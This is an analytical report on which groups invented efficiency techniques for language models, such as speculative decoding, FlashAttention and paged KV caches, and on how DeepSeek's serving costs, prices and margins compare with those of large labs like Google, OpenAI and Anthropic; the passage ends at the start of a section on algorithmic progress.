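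Noam Shazeer was the sole author of *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), which introduced multi-query attention, a design in which all the query heads share a single set of keys and values. In a small translation model, it cut decoding time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while the translation score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Each model took about two hours to train on 32 cores of Google's own AI chips, so the discovery needed very little of Google's compute. Google later used the design in PaLM. Grouped-query attention, a compromise between multi-query and standard attention that Meta adopted for its Llama models, also came from Google. Ainslie and colleagues, who introduced it, note that Markus Rabe had developed it independently.

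Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), another Google paper. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed a large group of models into one small model. Their more general method trains the small model on all of the large model's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. The small model can learn from these which objects resemble each other, since a large model shown a BMW will give "garbage truck" a higher probability than "carrot". They tested the method on a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Android voice search. An ordinary model classified 58.9% of the sound frames correctly, averaging the predictions of ten models raised this to 61.1%, and a single distilled model reached 60.8%.

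It is harder to say who invented speculative decoding. In *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) had a model guess several tokens at once and keep the longest run that passed a check. Stern was at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other two were at Google. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft first posted *Exploiting Speculative Execution for Accelerating Seq2seq Generation* in March 2022. They used a separate drafting model and described their work as the first to apply speculative execution, an idea from processor design, to sequence-to-sequence text generation.

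These early methods suited systems that always choose the most likely next token, but chat services usually pick tokens partly at random. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, November 2022) supplied the acceptance rule that preserves the large model's probabilities, so the method also works with random sampling. The team, at Google Research, measured a speed-up of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model. Three months later, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, which Google also owned, published the same core idea in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) and said they had worked independently. By December 2024, Google was using speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman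 and Matias, 2024).

### Serving software from universities

University groups contributed most to the software that runs trained models. Early serving systems handled requests in fixed batches, so a short reply had to wait for the longest one in its batch. In 2022, Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues at Seoul National University and the startup FriendliAI presented Orca, which lets requests join and leave the batch after every token, a technique engineers now call continuous batching.

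In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo split the attention calculation into blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory. The method gives the same answers as ordinary attention, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts its speed at two to three times that of standard code. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had shown in December 2021 that attention needs much less memory than its usual implementation uses. Dao and colleagues also counted how often the chip moves data between slow and fast memory, and designed their method to minimise these transfers.

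Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, borrowed paged memory from operating systems and built the vLLM serving system around it. The group, centred on Berkeley, measured two to four times the output of the best earlier systems, including Orca. LMSYS, a research group with Berkeley roots, soon used vLLM to run Chatbot Arena, its public site for comparing models. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, later found that vLLM was the most widely adopted of five serving systems in public Python projects on GitHub. Their data don't show what large labs run internally.

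### Chip makers and cloud companies

In 2019, Mohammad Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia published tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model among several chips so that they can run a model too large for one. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind used it to run the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model when they tested speculative decoding. Nvidia also publishes serving software, including TensorRT-LLM and, since 2025, Dynamo, which coordinates many servers. In 2022, the British chip maker Graphcore published a study of 8-bit number formats that DeepSeek cites in its V3 report.

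In a 2023 paper, Pratyush Patel of the University of Washington and colleagues at Microsoft described Splitwise, a system that runs prefill and decode on separate machines.

### What smaller developers added

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024 with its V2 model. Google had already shown with shared heads that a model could work with a much smaller cache, but latent attention shrank the cache in a new way, and Epoch AI cites it as evidence of DeepSeek's research taste. In January 2024, DeepSeek had also refined the mixture of experts by using many small experts along with a few that process every token.

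DeepSeek's work on sparse attention builds on earlier research. Shazeer's 2019 paper tested models that attended only to the latest 32 positions, and cited previous work on similar restrictions. In 2025, Jingyang Yuan and colleagues at DeepSeek, Peking University and the University of Washington published a version in which the model learns which earlier tokens to attend to, with a layout that chips can process quickly. DeepSeek used a later design in its V3.2 model the same year.

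Moonshot's main contribution is Mooncake, the system that serves its Kimi chatbot. Ruoyu Qin and colleagues at Moonshot and Tsinghua University described it in 2024. Mooncake separates prefill from decode, as Splitwise did before it. It also keeps KV caches in a pool spread across the cluster's ordinary memory and disks, so that any machine can reuse them.

### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

Speculative decoding shows how freely techniques move between these groups. Google researchers helped invent the method. EAGLE, a refinement from Peking University, Microsoft and the University of Waterloo, reuses the large model's internal results to draft better guesses. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* describes how Meta adapted EAGLE for its Llama models. Google's cloud service Vertex AI uses the third version, EAGLE-3, to serve open models, according to LMSYS's *From research to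 production* (2025). The drafter adds only 2–5% to the size of the main model and makes decoding about two to three times as fast.

Google has also continued to develop speculative decoding. Narasimhan and Menon (2025), in *Speculative cascades*, combined it with cascades, which send easy work to a small model and pass only the harder parts to a larger one. Matias (2026), in *A New Era of Discovery*, attributes the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash to two further refinements, checking a block of drafted tokens together and drafting several possible continuations at once. DeepSeek's DSpark, which appeared the same year, adjusts the draft to the load on the server.

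Refining a technique doesn't require a large organisation. In *Google Released Gemma-4 Four Days Ago. We Already Made It 1.72× Faster* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks reports training an EAGLE-3 drafter for a 31-billion-parameter Google model within four days of its release. Most of the difficulty was in the serving software, where the engineers had to fix three bugs and a memory leak. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) came from researchers who had grants from Google and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and computing time from Together AI, which hosts open models.

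### The attribution table

Companies rarely announce when they adopt a technique, so the last column names an early large-scale user, not necessarily the first.

| Technique | Main paper | Institutions | Early large-scale user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | Google | Unclear |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | Google, Jagiellonian University | Google |
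| Multi-query attention | Shazeer, 2019 | Google | Google (PaLM) |
| Tensor parallelism | Shoeybi and colleagues, 2019 | Nvidia | DeepMind (Chinchilla) |
| FlashAttention | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo | Meta (Llama) |
| Continuous batching | Yu and colleagues, 2022 | Seoul National University, FriendliAI | Users of vLLM |
| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, 2022; Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Google, DeepMind | Google (search) |
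| Grouped-query attention | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | Google | Meta (Llama) |
| Paged cache memory | Kwon and colleagues, 2023 | Berkeley and others | LMSYS (Chatbot Arena) |
| Separate prefill and decode | Patel and colleagues, 2023 | University of Washington, Microsoft | Moonshot (Kimi) |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Pooled KV cache | Qin and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot, Tsinghua University | Moonshot (Kimi) |
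| Learned sparse attention | Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek, Peking University, University of Washington | DeepSeek |

Of the 13 techniques, five came from Google, three from smaller developers and five from neither a large lab nor a smaller developer. These totals depend on how techniques are counted and credited. Counting the two kinds of shared heads as one technique would leave Google with four. Crediting the earliest version of each idea would move the mixture of experts and distillation from Google to academic researchers. DeepSeek would also lose sparse attention, leaving smaller developers with two.

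The type of technique seems to have influenced who could develop it. A university group can write serving software and test it on a few chips, using a model someone else has trained. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, tested vLLM on models Meta had released. Checking whether a new attention design preserves quality usually requires training models, which favours companies with their own hardware.

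### Barnett's study of the compute behind discoveries

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much hardware such discoveries take. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the invention of better methods. The study lists 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors used or cited as inspiration. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

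Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to check that quality hadn't dropped. Some still needed many chips, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on only eight.

Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute or hardware. About half used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The hardware estimate is less certain because 13 of the papers lack a usable hardware figure. Of those 13, 12 used at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-2, so the true share possible on eight H100s could be lower. However, researchers working under a limit could have run smaller experiments or let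 them run longer, which would raise both shares.

For innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware used rose by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost about $1.5 million a month to rent. A company like Zhipu can afford that, but few university groups can.

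Several items in the catalogue also make serving cheaper:

| Innovation | Year | Origin | FLOP in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Google | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Latent attention | 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Meta | 3.9 × 10^23 |

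Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, and a server can use the extra predictions as drafts for speculative decoding.

DeepSeek used about 80 times as much compute to develop latent attention as Google used for grouped-query attention a year earlier, and the general growth in compute requirements explains only a factor of about 2.5. These figures don't fit the view that small companies find clever methods using little compute while large labs advance by using more. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed FlashAttention but ruled out latent attention. DeepSeek may have used more compute than it needed, since Barnett measures how much researchers used, not the minimum required.

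Large labs have also made discoveries with very little compute. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations came from companies with a lot of compute, but grants that these innovations may not have needed much of it. Barnett estimates that Google's original experiments on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. DeepMind's 2022 study of how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text took about 2,600 times as much compute.

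### Discoveries that rest on earlier spending

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, early trials that never appeared in a paper, and the compute used for the earlier work a discovery builds on. Ainslie and colleagues' extra training for grouped-query attention took about 600 chip-days on Google's hardware, for 5% of the original training steps. At the same compute per step, training the original model would have taken about 12,000 chip-days. Someone without access to a trained model would have needed that compute too.

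Inventing speculative decoding also took almost no training, but demonstrating its value required a large model to speed up. Once companies began releasing such models openly, people outside the large labs could run similar experiments, as Thoughtworks did. This reliance on large models weakens the argument that the field could do without expensive training runs because techniques like this take little training to invent.

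Measuring the share of innovations possible under a compute cap also gives every innovation equal weight. If the half that took the most compute to develop produced most of the savings, losing it would remove far more than half the progress. Barnett suggests that future work compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra compute an older method would need to match it.

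### What published papers leave out

A count of papers includes only published techniques. Barnett built the catalogue from open models because their developers describe their methods, so it excludes anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google developed and kept private. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the attribution table, though both serve very large numbers of users. When a large lab mentions its methods, it may give few details. Matias says the new drafting techniques made Gemini's responses "substantially faster" but gives no measurements.

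Researchers have also found the same technique independently, as with speculative decoding and grouped-query attention. Closed labs have probably made some of these discoveries too, perhaps earlier, without anyone outside knowing.

Open developers gain credit by publishing and by citing their own work. Barnett warns that the catalogue probably overstates China's share because companies tend to cite themselves. Even so, only five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself.

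A published speed-up may also be smaller in practice, so even a widely cited method can save little on a busy server. According to Liu and colleagues, evaluations of speculative decoding had mostly relied on research prototypes and unrealistically small batches.

Unpublished work at closed labs would mostly add to the large labs' total, so the smaller developers' share of basic inventions is probably lower than the three out of 13 counted here. Google's papers from 2015 to 2023 also make it hard to argue that large labs neglected efficiency until DeepSeek showed them how. The published record is much weaker evidence about who leads now, because outsiders are least likely to know about the newest methods at closed labs.

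## How efficiently smaller developers and large labs serve their models

The best evidence of how well a company runs its own service is operating data on tokens per chip, energy per reply and the margin between prices and costs. Most developers publish little of this data. DeepSeek has published the most, so this section starts with its figures, although DeepSeek chose and calculated nearly all of them itself.

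### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek's best-known figure is for training, not serving. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, or just under two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Extending the model to longer contexts took 119,000, and the later rounds of training took 5,000.

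The V3 report states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is also an assumed rental cost, so it includes no salaries and doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, cites V3 as an example of reducing training to a single dollar figure, and reports elapsed time instead as a more representative measure. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at the same rental rate. Most of that time was spent applying a training recipe that had already been worked out.

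The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of one final training run at a large lab. People often compared it with a lab's whole compute budget, which also covers experiments and serving users.

### One day of DeepSeek's service in 2025

DeepSeek released figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or about 1,814 chips. The Decoder reports that they processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, and that 56.3% of the input came from caches.

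At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's day of serving cost $87,072, or about $0.52 per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reprints DeepSeek's text, reports that a server doing decode generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip, while each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. DeepSeek was therefore using large batches and replying fairly slowly to each user, which makes decode cheap.

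DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned by charging R1's prices for every token:

| Tokens | Quantity | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

This theoretical revenue is 6.5 times the rent, which gives the widely quoted profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. DeepSeek earned less than this because, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Still, 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the rent.

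The cost side is also favourable because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when demand dropped, so the cost of serving included only the servers in use. The service peaked at 278 servers. A company with no other work for them would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, raising the cost by 23%.

### V4, V4.1-Flash and DeepInfer

DeepSeek's 2026 models need much less hardware per token with long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4* covers the small V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic per token and 7% of the cache that V3.2 needed. DeepSeek placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

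V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. It has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but uses only 8 billion of them per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Its cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and 437 times smaller than that of DeepSeek's first model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would phase out V4-Pro and send requests for it to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1 model was ready.

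These figures describe what the model needs but don't show how much a working service gets from its chips. DeepSeek gave some information about that on 20 October 2026, when it released its serving software, DeepInfer. According to *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026), one cluster serves 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times as many as DeepSeek's whole service handled on that day in February 2025. At off-peak prices, the tokens are worth $38 per chip-hour.

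卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek keeps agents' caches for three days and chatbot caches for seven, in a storage system of about 100 pebibytes (roughly 113 million gigabytes). It keeps the separate cache for recent tokens in ordinary memory for about 180 seconds, and more than 98% of requests for that data still find it there. Varying the number of drafted tokens the model checks raised output by 6% over always checking five. Most of DeepSeek's advantage therefore seems to come from its small cache and from reusing it, while speculative decoding seems to add comparatively little on a busy system.

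### Why $38 an hour is neither revenue nor profit

The $38 is billable output, meaning the tokens a chip processes in an hour multiplied by their list prices. Revenue is only what customers pay, and DeepSeek's website and app were free in the 2025 figures. Profit is the revenue left after the company pays for chips, electricity, storage, networks, staff and research.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that a very large cloud company pays $2.26 an hour to own and run one of Nvidia's B300 chips. If DeepSeek's costs were similar and customers paid for every token, 94% of the $38 would remain after paying for the chips. Neither condition is known to hold. In a more cautious example, 腾讯科技 assumes a full cost of $10 an hour, at which a provider breaks even if it bills for 26.3% of its maximum output.

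腾讯科技 lists what DeepSeek hasn't published: the hardware in the cluster, its costs, the share of traffic that pays and how it would count the revenue. The mix of tokens is also missing. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Since output costs 200 times as much as cached input, a small change in the mix makes a large difference to what $38 means. Two invented mixes show this:

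| Cached input | New input | Output | Average price per million | Tokens per chip-hour at $38 | Chips needed for 155 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 1% | $0.012 | 3.2 billion | 2,000 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | $0.027 | 1.4 billion | 4,500 |

An outsider therefore can't calculate DeepSeek's tokens per chip-hour to within a factor of two, even knowing the daily total and the billable output. The 155 trillion tokens are probably mostly cached input, which the chips barely have to process.

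Another company that downloads DeepInfer may not reach $38 either. The software runs only V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Huawei's Ascend 950, and DeepSeek has withheld the code for managing caches and balancing load because it depends on DeepSeek's internal systems. The smallest setup that DeepSeek calls efficient has 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode.

In August 2026, 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* cited reports that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at a rate of $400–500 million a year, with a gross margin above 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, so a margin above 50% means that revenue is more than twice those costs. DeepSeek's actual margin may still be well short of the 85% in the 2025 calculation.

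### What the large labs disclose

No large lab has published tokens per chip-hour for its main service. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Open-Source Tool to Cut AI Operating Costs* (2026) notes that AI companies usually keep such production techniques to themselves. Google has released the best physical measurement. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. That figure includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines held in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours.

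A 33-fold fall in energy per prompt in a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that large labs neglect efficiency. Energy is also a better measure than price because it doesn't include a profit margin. But the figure is for the median prompt, not for a fixed task or level of quality. If Google sends more prompts to small models, or if people ask shorter questions, energy per prompt falls without any model becoming more efficient. The median is also a poor guide to long agent sessions, which use far more energy than a typical question.

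Large labs have sometimes cut the price of an unchanged model. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The company said it was the same model running on more efficient serving software. That is plausible, but customers could not tell from the price whether OpenAI had reduced its serving costs or accepted a lower profit margin.

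The large labs also sell smaller, cheaper models, including Google's Flash line, Anthropic's Haiku and low-cost versions of OpenAI's GPT. In September 2026, 华尔街见闻 asked in a headline whether GPT had become cheaper than DeepSeek, and in October it reported a 75% drop in the running cost of Claude Haiku 5.5. Small models are the right comparison for V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in its family.

Custom hardware is another way to save money. Google runs Gemini on AI chips it designs itself, called TPUs, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on each chip. It is unclear how much this lowers Google's cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* promised independent results for Google's seventh-generation TPU in August 2026, but the firm's November comparison of agent workloads still covered only Nvidia and AMD chips.

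Margins are better documented, mostly through leaks. 腾讯科技 cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025, short of the 46% it had expected. Anthropic expected a margin of about 40% for 2025, up from a negative margin in 2024 but ten percentage points below its earlier goal. Inference had cost both companies more than planned.

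A lab can use its chips well and still have a disappointing margin, because many customers pay a fixed monthly fee and heavier use raises costs without raising revenue. OpenAI's inference spending grew from an estimated $1.8 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025, but total spending can grow while the cost of each token falls. If OpenAI spends 67 cents of every dollar it earns on providing the service, its high prices can't be mostly profit.

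### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs each one through the same set of tests and divides the bill by the number of tasks. Its August 2026 results, as 华尔街见闻 reported them, were:

| Model | Developer | Cost per task | Relative to V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.03 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $0.86 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.86 | 62 |
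| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 | 105 |

Low cost seems to be a feature of DeepSeek's small model rather than of smaller developers as a group. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both smaller developers, but the cost gap between them is 29-fold, while the gap between Moonshot and OpenAI is about twofold. Headlines, such as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), focused on the 105-fold gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic.

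Cost per task also doesn't account for differences in ability among the four models. Customers with simple work would waste money on Fable, but those who need the strongest model can't choose V4-Flash to save 99% of the bill.

DeepSeek's price advantage has since narrowed. By October, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* put its newer model at $0.26 per task. Artificial Analysis had changed several of the tests, so some of the ninefold increase probably comes from harder or longer tasks. DeepSeek's prices also rose. In July, V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. V4.1-Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20 at peak hours and half that off-peak. Even the off-peak output price is more than double V4-Flash's July price, although DeepSeek advertised the new rates as savings from a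 more efficient architecture, which may be true for former V4-Pro customers.

V4.1-Flash also combines low token prices with a middling total cost. Its input and output prices are below the median for large open-weight models, yet it ranks only 21st of 43 on cost per task. It generated 210 million output tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 140 million. At $1.20 per million, that output cost $252. The median number of tokens at the median price of $1.68 per million would have cost $235, so V4.1-Flash's output cost 7% more despite its 29% lower price.

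Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the pair that Chen and colleagues compared, show the same effect more strongly. For Gemini to cost 22% more at a listed price 78% lower, it must have used roughly five and a half times as many billable tokens:

relative bill = relative price × relative tokens = 0.22 × 5.5 ≈ 1.2

Both models come from large labs, so developer size doesn't explain the difference. A model that generates less text can save its provider as much chip time as faster serving software.

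### The same models on the same chips

Prices and bills include margins. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark avoids this by running open models on different chips, measuring their output and applying an estimate of what each chip costs to own. Its agent test replays real sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and in a typical session up to 99.2% of the input could come from the cache. The costs per million tokens are therefore very low and can't be compared with costs for short chats.

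SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gave these costs per million tokens in September 2026, at a speed of 50 tokens a second for each user:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia GB300 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | $0.004 | $0.006 | $0.006 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | $0.011 | $0.011 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397 billion | $0.014 | no result | $0.006 |
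| GLM-5.2/5.3 | Zhipu | 744 billion | no result | no result | $0.024 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | $0.103 | $0.038 | $0.063 |

The results support DeepSeek's claim that its new design is cheap to run. On a B300, V4.1-Flash costs about a third as much as V4-Pro and one twenty-sixth as much as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters as V4.1-Flash, but that explains only part of the gap between them. When each model runs on its best chip in the table, Kimi K3 costs about ten times as much as V4.1-Flash.

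The benchmark also allows a rough check of the $38. By November, SemiAnalysis put the cost of serving V4.1-Flash on a B300 at $0.001 per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user. For a chip that costs $2.26 an hour, that works out to about 2.3 billion tokens an hour, almost all of them from the cache. This is between the 1.4 billion and 3.2 billion in the two invented mixes, so DeepSeek's figure is plausible for a busy cluster that serves mostly agents. The check is rough because a cost rounded to $0.001 could be anything from $0.0005 to $0.0015.

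How fast each user receives tokens affects serving efficiency as much as the choice of model does. In one configuration, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, a factor of about 30. Providers can charge more for fast replies, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is evaluating specialised chips to deliver them. Smaller developers also sell speed. Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi use software called TileRT, which in its tested form serves one request at a time on each decode server. A provider with excellent engineers can therefore still have a high cost per token because its customers want fast replies.

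InferenceX compares mostly smaller developers with each other, so it can't settle how they compare with large labs. Its November list contains no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, since testers can't load a closed model onto their own chips. The tests also use public serving software, which may be worse than what the developers use themselves.

### Why prices fall

Two studies have measured how quickly the price of a given level of ability falls. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Epoch AI (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several tests. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctorate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

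In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token, and found a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Their method is closer to what customers experience because it counts the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which the price per token leaves out. The difference between the two studies is a reason not to forecast costs from token prices.

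Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the decline came from better methods. They looked only at open models, because many companies can host the same one and competition should keep margins thin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times a year that they attribute to algorithms. On that estimate, cheaper hardware and thinner margins together account for another factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

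Competition doesn't remove margins entirely, as the market for V4.1-Flash shows. On 8 October 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies selling it. A job with a million new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost:

| Seller | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | $0.023 | $0.424 | $0.07 |
| InferenceNet | $0.045 | $0.30 | $0.08 |
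| Relace | $0.018 | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.42 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the cost of the job varies sixfold. Some sellers may be taking losses to attract customers, and others may offer slower replies or lower precision. DeepSeek is the most expensive of the four for this job but would be the cheapest for an agent that mostly rereads old text. It charges $0.003 to $0.006 per million cached tokens, while the others charge at least $0.01.

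Between 2 October and the November results, the cost of running V4.1-Flash on a B300 fell by 56%. The chip and model were the same, so the saving came from better serving software and settings. Over a similar period, the cost of running Zhipu's GLM fell by 53% on Nvidia's B200 but rose by 7% on AMD's MI355X, so software progress doesn't reach every chip at once.

Changing the chip can matter just as much. Kimi K3 cost $0.103 per million tokens on a B300 and $0.038 on a GB300 system, which joins 72 chips with fast links. Nvidia claims a larger reduction, with a cost per token up to 35 times lower on GB300 systems than on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 (Bacudo, 2026, *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*). That figure is the best case, for very fast replies, which older chips handle poorly. Nvidia sells the chips, though the underlying data are from SemiAnalysis.

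Any developer that can buy the newest chips gets these hardware gains, but developers with more money and no export restrictions can usually buy them sooner. A Chinese competitor may therefore have to improve its software to match some of the savings a large lab gets from new chips.

### Who serves most efficiently

Profit margins can't explain the price gap between DeepSeek's cheapest model and the large labs' best ones. If DeepSeek keeps half of the $0.03 price of a task on V4-Flash and Anthropic keeps 40% of the $3.15 price on Fable 5, in line with the reported company-wide margins, the tasks cost them $0.015 and $1.89 to serve, a ratio of 126. Even if Anthropic kept 90%, its cost would be about $0.32, still 21 times DeepSeek's, so a task on Fable 5 must use much more hardware.

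But hardware per task depends on the model's size, the length of its answers and the speed of its replies, as well as on the quality of the serving system. Fable 5 and V4-Flash also differ in ability, so the ratio does not measure the relative skill of the two engineering teams. In the best available comparison at similar quality, by Cole and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with its working time cut scored slightly higher than V4.1-Flash at about the same cost. This single test covers one low level of quality and uses customer prices, but it shows no sign of a large DeepSeek lead.

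DeepSeek has a well-supported lead in one area, the cost of long agent sessions, where V4.1-Flash is exceptionally cheap among open models that outsiders can test. Moonshot's results show that smaller developers in general don't share this lead. Google's energy figures and OpenAI's price cut are evidence that large labs' costs also fall quickly, but no public data show whether these labs get more out of an hour of chip time than DeepSeek does.

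## How much AI progress comes from better methods rather than more compute

Serving costs show how cheaply a company runs its models, but not how those models became so capable. A developer can train a better model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. The popular picture of large labs that simply buy chips would be about right if nearly all recent progress had come from more compute, but a large contribution from methods would mean that the labs at the frontier had also been getting better at training.

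"Methods" here means everything except the amount of compute: model design, training procedure, and data selection and preparation. Researchers usually call improvements in any of these "algorithmic progress", even though much of the gain may come from data.

### Expressing a better method as compute

To compare two methods, researchers work out how much training compute each one needs to reach the same level of capability, Q. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

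compute-equivalent gain = C_old(Q) / C_new(Q)

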